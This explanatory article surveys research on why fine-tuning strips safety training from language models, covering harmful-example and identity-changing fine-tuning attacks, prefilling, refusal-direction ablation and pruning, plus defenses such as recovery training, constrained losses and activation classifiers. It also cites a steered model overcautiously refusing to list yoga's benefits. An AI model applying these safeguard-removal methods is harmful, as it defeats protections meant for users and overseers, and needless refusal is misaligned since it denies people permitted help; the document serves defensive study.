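# Why fine-tuning undoes the safety training of language models

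## How a small amount of fine-tuning removes safeguards

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, companies train it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small new dataset, usually to fit it to one job, such as answering a shop's customers in the shop's tone. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove these refusals, though they still disagree about why. Ten examples chosen for the purpose can be enough, and ordinary data with nothing harmful in it can weaken the refusals by accident.

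The problem arises wherever outsiders can train a model. Anyone can download an open model, such as Meta's Llama, and train it themselves. With a closed model, the developer keeps the model, and customers upload examples and get access to the altered version. Google Cloud still sells fine-tuning of Google's closed Gemini models, and Microsoft offers it for several of OpenAI's models, according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. OpenAI is closing its own self-serve fine-tuning service. Under the schedule in its *Deprecations* page, new customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

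### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's learning is stored in its weights, billions of numbers arranged mostly in matrices, which stay fixed while it runs. Activations are the temporary numbers produced as text passes through those matrices, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Some explanations of lost safety are about the weights, and others are about the activations.

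Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The training program computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. One full pass through the data is an epoch.

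A base model comes out of this procedure after training on an enormous body of text. It continues text, and it has no settled habit of refusing. Developers turn it into an aligned model in two stages. First they show it examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and apply the same loss to the answers alone:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. The second stage trains the model using comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of two answers is better, a separate model learns from these judgments to score answers, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting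 model.

Both methods try to keep the model from straying too far from where it began. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence between two probability distributions, P and Q, over the next token:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose only two tokens can start the reply to a harmful request, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure". The aligned model P gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model Q gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If P instead gave 0.6 and 0.4 and Q gave 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be only 0.02, and it would be zero if the distributions were identical. The divergence also depends on the order of the models, so swapping P and Q in the first example gives 1.36.

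### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning starts from the aligned model's weights, θ, and looks for a change Δθ that makes the answers in the new dataset as probable as possible:

minimize over Δθ: −Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each training example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. The loss formula has no term for safety. If the dataset has no harmful requests, the loss is the same whether or not the model would still refuse one, so nothing in the procedure protects the refusals.

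Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Most people use something cheaper, and the commonest choice is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A matrix of rank 1, for instance, turns every input into some multiple of the same vector. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

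B has r columns and A has r rows, so the added change has rank at most r, and the constant α scales it. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 16, LoRA instead trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that total. On most models, this is still enough to remove refusals.

### The experiments of 2023

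Later work has tried to explain the results that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's paid service for the latter. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. Later papers call this test set HEx-PHI. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers reported the share that got a 5.

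That share is a strict form of the attack success rate, the fraction of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Some studies count any response other than a refusal as a success, which can make the same model look less safe, so figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
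| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, with images) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt for each dataset before and after training, so the prompt cannot have caused the rise.

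The harmful fine-tuning used harmful requests paired with answers that complied, and ran for five epochs. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. On Llama, all ten examples fit into a single batch, so the attack took five gradient steps. None of the training requests appeared in the test, which means the models had learned something broader than the ten bad answers. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data did not stop the attack.

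Fine-tuning data can remove safeguards even when moderation filters don't flag it. Qi and colleagues showed this with ten identity-changing examples. In these short conversations, the model takes the name AOA, for "absolutely obedient agent", and either repeats its new identity or carries out a harmless request, such as writing something funny about cats, after a fixed and eager opening line. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. The original models, given the same system prompt, produced no answers with the top harmfulness score. For fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of such answers rose from 7.3% after three epochs to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

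Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, the sort of data that a well-meaning customer might use. Fine-tuning for one epoch on either dataset weakened the safeguards less than the deliberate attacks did, but it weakened them in every case, even at the officially recommended settings for Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened them further. The safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than those for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, that the model forgets its earlier training or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but did not pursue them further.

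### The same attack on later models

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The models date from 2024 and have only 7 to 9 billion weights, so the results provide little direct evidence about today's largest systems. The training set had 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The researchers tested the models on 1,900 questions from four public benchmarks and had three other models vote on whether each answer was unsafe. The vote agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 answers.

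The study compared six fine-tuning methods that need little compute: LoRA, three related methods, and two kinds of preference training, DPO and ORPO, with the preferences reversed so that the harmful answer counted as the better one. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss, so it makes the refusal less likely while teaching the harmful answer word by word. The study also included full fine-tuning for comparison. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

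| Model | Before | LoRA | ORPO | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| GLM-4 9B | 25% | 75% | 69% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 9% | 80% | 51% |

Mistral had little safety to lose. LoRA barely affected the safety of Google's Gemma 2, but ORPO, which also trained under 1% of the weights, damaged it more than full fine-tuning did. How hard a model is to corrupt therefore appears to depend on what the training rewards as well as on how many weights it can change. For one harmful prompt, Zhang and colleagues translated the activations at each layer of Gemma 2 into the tokens they most favored. Words like "sorry" still appeared in the deep layers after LoRA, but harmful content had replaced them after ORPO. One prompt is weak evidence, and the researchers could not find out why Gemma 2 held up better than the other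 models because Google has not published its safety data.

### Four facts to explain

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards with very few examples. LoRA fine-tuning on 13 examples, one per category, sharply raised the share of unsafe answers from every model that Zhang and colleagues tested except Gemma 2. Ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, which OpenAI had worked hard to build in. Microsoft tells its customers that ten examples, the minimum its service accepts, are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be good advice about tone or format but does not hold for safeguards.

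Fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove safeguards, and this still happens in models released after 2023. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and tracked its safety with a separate scoring model. The score fell from about 5 to below 1. Learning harmful content from the new data therefore cannot fully explain the loss of safeguards.

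General ability falls less than safety. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on knowledge, arithmetic, reading and physical common sense, using four standard tests. The average score was 74.7 before the attack and 73.6 after ORPO, while the average share of unsafe answers rose from 29% to 75%. LoRA lowered the score further, to 68.5, but some of that drop came from formatting errors. Llama 3.1, for example, put 22% of its answers on the reading test in the wrong format. Training on data full of harmful answers would naturally weaken refusals most, so these figures alone do not prove that safety is more fragile than other skills.

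Finally, a few safety examples can bring refusals back. When Qi and colleagues mixed ten examples of refusals into the identity-changing data, the harmfulness rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 87.3% to 13.0%. Mixing a hundred refusals with a hundred harmful examples lowered it from 91.8% to 23.0%. The model was still less safe than the original in both cases, and because the refusals were part of the same training run, the result is closer to prevention than to repair. Zhang and colleagues tried repair after the attack, using 500 or 950 examples, and the outcome depended heavily on the data. The smaller set reduced a corrupted Llama 3.1's unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. The best repair came from the attack's own 390 questions, with the harmful answer and the refusal swapped.

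## The view that safety training changes only the first few tokens

One explanation is that safety training changes so little that a few gradient steps can undo it. On this view, the model learns to open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal but otherwise behaves much like the base model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) called this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, small models from 2023 and early 2024, so their figures describe that generation of models.

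### How little a refusal requires

On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the aligned Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To find out how much those few words matter, Qi and colleagues started each of the base models' answers with a refusal phrase and let the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

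| Start of the answer | Llama 2 base | Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their answers started with the most effective refusal phrase, the base models gave harmful answers almost as rarely as the aligned models, which did so 0% (Llama 2) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time without an added phrase. Text that begins with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary writing.

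So a change to the opening would be enough to make a model look safe. To check whether real safety training stops there, the researchers compared aligned and base models position by position. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to all 330 requests, ran both models over those answers, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for each next token. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted much the same continuation as the base model. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar decline in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 some twenty tokens in.

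Accordingly, the aligned Llama 2 was easy to steer into harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, an older and broader idea from 2023 that alignment mostly changes the format a model uses when interacting with users.

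### Why a few gradient steps are enough

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

In an invented example, the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 in the aligned model, and once that token is in place, the rest of the answer follows with a probability of 0.9. The whole harmful answer then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. If fine-tuning raises the first token's probability to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the probability of the whole answer becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. That is 500 times higher, although the model has learned nothing new about how to write the rest.

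Fine-tuning would act on the first token before the others because nearly all the possible reduction in loss is there. In the aligned model, that token contributes −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss, while all the later tokens together contribute about 0.1.

Qi and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study. The loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also moved furthest from the original model's. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Because the fine-tuning trained all token positions at once, this run can't prove that the change at the first few tokens caused the rise.

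Harmless data also produced large gradients at the opening, but for a different reason. Alignment had made Llama 2 assign very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many task datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch causes large updates at the positions where refusals begin, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates damage the refusals as a side effect. Ten gradient steps raised the attack success rate to 22.1% on SAMSum (summaries of chats) and 13.6% on SQL Create Context (questions to turn into database queries). More than 600 steps raised it only a little further, to 25.5% and 14.9%.

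A side experiment in the same paper supports this. Increasing the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up, cut the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.8% and left the summaries just as good. Warm-up did not help when the model was fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples, where the rate was 89.4% with it and 88.9% without. Large early updates may therefore explain much of the accidental loss of safety in these runs, but training on a dataset that rewards harmful answers will undo the safety training even without them.

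### Why safety training stops at the opening

Neither stage of alignment gives a model much practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. In the supervised stage, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In the reinforcement stage, the model is scored on answers it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely generates a harmful opening, so it rarely gets a low score for continuing one.

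Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive a further reason from the gradient. A base model that has read "I cannot fulfill" already knows roughly how refusals go, so the rest of the refusal has little to teach it. To make this precise, they assume that beyond some position in the answer, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token. When one token already has nearly all the probability, a small change in the scores barely moves anything, and the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights obeys

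‖∇p‖ < C · √(2ε)

where C limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. If ε is 0.01 the bound is about 0.14C, and if ε is 0.0001 it is about 0.014C. Later tokens then contribute little to the gradient in both supervised training and DPO, and most of the change goes to the opening. Because a single step leaves the later predictions almost where they were, nearly the same bound applies at the next step. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument in this way to any fixed number of steps, provided the learning rate is small enough.

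The weak point of the derivation is its assumption, and Lyu and colleagues accept that it holds only in a weaker form. When they measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions but leveled off at around 0.5. That is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, but an ε of 0.5 makes the bound equal to C, which rules out nothing. The derivation explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size in a real model.

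Bach and colleagues also find the training signal concentrated at the start, but they explain it differently. They argue that early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that shape them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. Their argument is less formal, and the two mechanisms could operate together.

### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

If the trouble is that models never practice stopping, an obvious remedy is to make them practice. Qi and colleagues built 256 triplets, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In these recovery examples, the answer starts with the first k tokens of h and then breaks off abruptly into the refusal. The training objective was

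minimize α · E[−log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where E denotes an average over the examples. The first term rewards the refusal after a harmful start. The second keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary requests x′ from Alpaca, paired with the answers y′ that the original model had given. The weight α was 0.2. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Meta has not released its alignment data, so the researchers could not retrain Llama 2 from the base model and applied the method on top of the finished chat model.

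The table compares attack success rates on HEx-PHI for the original and retrained Llama 2. The upper rows cover attacks on a model in use, and the lower rows cover further fine-tuning.

| Test | Original | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings, worst answer kept | 54.9% | 11.3% |
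| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on identity-changing examples | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% |

The method worked well against prefilling, which closely resembles its training data, and it reduced general ability only slightly. But the protection depended on how long the harmful starts in training were. When they were at most five tokens long, a 40-token prefill still succeeded 41.8% of the time.

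In the last four rows, which matter most for fine-tuning, recovery examples removed most of the accidental damage from harmless data, but deliberate attacks still succeeded more than half the time. A model trained to refuse as much as 100 tokens into an answer should have resisted much better if the only problem were that the original safety training changed just the first few tokens. Harmful examples train the model on every token of a harmful answer, so they can presumably weaken refusals that come later in the answer too.

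### Holding the first five tokens in place

The second remedy leaves the aligned model alone and changes the loss used in fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with

minimize −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log[ p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ) ] )

Here p(yₜ) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer's token at position t, and p₀(yₜ) is the probability from the original aligned model, both given the request and the earlier tokens. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant βₜ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the original at position t.

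The gradient is easier to interpret than the formula. At each position it equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ · log[ p₀(yₜ) / p(yₜ) ] )

At the start of training, the two models give each token the same probability, so the logarithm is zero, the weight is 1, and the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The weight shrinks as training makes a token more probable. If a token has become ten times as probable, a β of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.89, which barely slows training. A β of 0.5 gives 0.48, and a β of 2 gives 0.02, which practically stops the probability from rising further. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss and with the constrained one.

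| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary → constrained | Gemma, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
| Identity-changing examples | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret phrase | 90.9% → 10.9% | 82.3% → 1.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 2.4% |

The models still learned their tasks with the constrained loss, though sometimes slightly less well. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy from 25.5% to 37.4% with the constrained loss and to 41.7% with the ordinary one. Gemma did at least as well with the constrained loss as with the ordinary one.

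This is the best evidence for the first-token view because it comes from constraining the opening instead of just observing it. Later tokens remained almost free to change, and safety mostly survived. When β was 0.1 everywhere, which freed the opening too, the attack using harmful examples succeeded 86.2% of the time. When β was 2 everywhere, the model stayed safe but learned less well. It still learned most of the SQL task, but its GSM8k accuracy fell to 2.1%, far below its accuracy before fine-tuning.

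The result depends on warm-up. The constraint has no effect at the first step, so a few full-sized updates can break the refusals before it starts to work. Without warm-up, attacks using harmful examples succeeded 29.1% of the time, and those using identity-changing examples succeeded 69.6% of the time.

The defense also requires control of the training loss. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could adopt it, but someone who has downloaded an open model can use the ordinary loss instead. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) showed on both open and commercial models that fine-tuning can also defeat safeguards without relying on the first tokens.

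### Later models and longer answers

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested how far into an answer protection reaches by prefilling answers with harmful text up to thousands of tokens long. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted short prefills better than most models, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 tokens, depending on the test set, while the standard version almost never refused. Recovery training extended protection further into the answer, but the model still often failed to refuse.

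It was also fragile. Fifty steps of LoRA fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca data cut that model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. In the earlier Llama 2 experiments, recovery training had held up well against fine-tuning on harmless data, but those experiments tested the fine-tuned models with plain requests. Models seem to lose the ability to stop partway through an answer more easily than the ability to refuse at the start.

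Zhang and colleagues propose a defense that works while the model is answering. In chat models, a special marker begins each assistant turn, and safety training ties refusals closely to that spot. Inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. A second version instead applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if they indicate harm. The classifier caught nearly all harmful answers up to 2,500 tokens into an answer. When Gemma 2 was fine-tuned on harmful data, the classifier still caught about 90% of harmful answers after a 100-token prefill.

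Fine-tuning can thus remove a model's refusals while leaving activations that distinguish harmful text from harmless text. This distinction need not come from safety training, since a base model might also represent it. The defense works only where the operator controls the software that runs the model, because anyone running their own copy can switch it off.

Another approach is to make the original safety training reach deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied DPO to pairs of safe and unsafe answers, sorted from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer already resembled the safe one. Training ran in three stages, and after each stage a frozen copy of the current model became the new reference model. They used versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5 that others had modified to remove refusals.

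To measure depth, they calculated how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO, which made the typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the curriculum, which made it about 8,000 times less likely. Prefilling attacks on Qwen3 succeeded 60.0% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% of the time after the curriculum.

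The figure for standard DPO doesn't fit the first-token view well, because a 27-fold reduction that far into an answer is a real change. The depth of safety training probably depends on the training method, and DPO trains directly on complete unsafe answers. But the reduction did not stop most prefilling attacks on Qwen3. Kumar and colleagues did not fine-tune their finished models any further, so their results don't show whether the deeper changes would survive fine-tuning.

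There is little evidence on models that reason before they answer. Zhang and colleagues tested two, OpenAI's open gpt-oss and a small Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut gpt-oss's refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, so its refusals were as easy to bypass as those of older models. The Qwen model often failed to refuse even when the researchers inserted the marker again, although the classifier still detected the harm. Because these tests used prefilled answers, they don't show whether reasoning before the answer makes refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning.

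## The view that safety depends on few weights and few directions

The first-token account describes what a model writes, while another explanation concerns the mechanism inside the model that produces refusals. If refusals depend mostly on a small part of the model, a small change could disable them and leave other abilities intact, which is roughly what fine-tuning appears to do. In 2024, one group of researchers found a small set of weights that fits this description, and another found a single direction in the activations. Both showed that a small change to the model can switch refusals off. The evidence that fine-tuning switches them off in the same way is mixed.

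### Weights that matter for safety alone

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat. Even refusing takes general ability, since the model has to understand the request and write a grammatical reply. The researchers therefore looked for weights that matter for refusals and little else.

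They used two sets of prompts and answers. The safety set paired harmful requests with Llama 2's own refusals, and the usefulness set was Alpaca without its safety-related examples. On each set, they gave every weight w a score:

s(w) = average of | w · ∂L/∂w |

Here L is the loss on the answer and ∂L/∂w is its gradient, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero.

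Within each row of a matrix, the researchers picked the weights with the highest safety scores, except those that also ranked high for usefulness. The table shows invented scores for a matrix with two rows and four columns.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, safety | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 1, usefulness | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Row 2, safety | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
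| Row 2, usefulness | 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Suppose the cutoff is the top half of each row. In row 1, columns 1 and 2 have the highest safety scores, but column 1 is also in the top half for usefulness, so only column 2 remains. In row 2, columns 3 and 4 have the highest scores for both safety and usefulness, so nothing remains. The safety-critical set is therefore one weight out of eight. Wei and colleagues call each such matrix entry a "neuron", though the word usually means a unit with many weights.

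A parallel method works on ranks. For each matrix W, the researchers found the directions in which its outputs were largest, once for the safety data and once for the usefulness data. Projecting onto the leading directions gives two matrices, Πₛ for safety and Πᵤ for usefulness. The part they removed was

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Πₛ keeps what W contributes to the main safety directions, and I − Πᵤ then strips out whatever lies along the main usefulness directions. What remains is a low-rank change, the kind that LoRA makes.

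### Removing the safety-critical weights

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from zero to nearly 100%. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. Average accuracy on six standard tests was 0.58 before the change and stayed above 0.5 after it. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, also ended most refusals. In one such run, the attack success rate reached 71% while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

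The rank result is the cleaner of the two. Three of the six tests offer two choices and the others usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 0.375. A drop from 0.58 to 0.5 therefore removes more than a third of the model's margin over guessing.

Accuracy fell much further when the researchers skipped the subtraction. Removing the weights with the top safety scores, including those also useful for other tasks, ended refusals but cut accuracy to about 0.35. Removing just the top safety rank cut it to 0.38. Accuracy that low is close to guessing, so much of what produces a refusal must also support general ability. The small safety-critical set is what remains after subtracting this shared part, and the same subtraction might well leave a small set for many other behaviors.

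### Freezing them does not stop fine-tuning

If fine-tuning breaks refusals by changing the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuning the 7B model on harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives attack success rates.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
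|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when fine-tuning used only ten examples. With a hundred examples, freezing two thirds of the weights lowered the rate by only five points. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the view, that fine-tuning removes safety by damaging a few special weights. Wei and colleagues infer that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old mechanism, though they did not trace any. The unfrozen weights were numerous enough to allow this, since a third of a 7B model is about two billion weights and LoRA can remove refusals by training a tiny fraction of that number.

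Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of new routes in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 100 harmful examples. As each damaged model answered, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this restored refusals when done at about layer 15 or later. The researchers then froze the first 18 layers and repeated the fine-tuning. The refusal rate still fell from above 90% to at most 1%, but the damage was now done in the unfrozen layers, and the replacement restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28 onward.

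The other five models also stopped refusing almost entirely, but freezing made their answers less harmful, according to a separate safety classifier. For the 13B version of OLMo 2, the share of unsafe answers fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, depending on the run. Many of the new answers neither refused nor gave harmful help.

Layer freezing could still protect a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident. The partly frozen Llama refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of a 100-example training set was harmful, but at most 14% of them when 15% of the set was harmful.

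Sparsity explains why deleting a few weights can stop a model from refusing. It explains much less about fine-tuning, which can do the same without changing those weights. A mechanism that occupies little of the model may still be easy for training to bypass. But nobody has shown that a model with a less sparse mechanism would resist fine-tuning better, and Wei and colleagues tested only Llama 2.

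### One direction in the activations

One can picture a token's activations at any layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space often corresponds to some property of the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that corresponds to refusing. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

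r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

These activations came from just after the instruction, shortly before the model starts its answer, so the direction may be the internal counterpart of the first-token effect.

To test whether r controls refusals, the researchers removed it from the activations. Write r̂ for r scaled to length 1. An activation x then becomes

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

As a made-up example in two dimensions, let r̂ be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (5, 5). The component of x along r̂ is 0.6 · 5 + 0.8 · 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r̂ from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂.

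The result was similar in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer once the direction was removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body.

Removing the direction corresponds to a low-rank change in the weights. If a matrix W turns an input h into an output Wh, the output without its component along r̂ is

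Wh − r̂ (r̂ᵀ W h) = (W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W) h

The subtracted matrix r̂ r̂ᵀ W is a column multiplied by a row, so its rank is 1. LoRA can represent such a change in each matrix it covers, even at its lowest setting, rank 1.

General ability barely declined. The largest Llama 3 model's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

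The effect was weaker when Llama 2 had its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. On another test, HarmBench, the altered 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without that prompt and 22.6% with it, so it could still refuse in some circumstances. The study shows that a tiny change can disable most refusals, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes that change. Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

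### Several directions, and a separate signal for harm

Later studies found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that trigger refusals when added and end them when removed. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

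λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

of n perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ. Cones with up to five dimensions worked in every model tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added.

Perpendicular directions can still affect one another as activations pass through later layers. The researchers therefore also searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others, and found several. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of these together prevented more refusals than removing Arditi's single direction. The search trained every direction toward the same target answers, so it may have missed other mechanisms.

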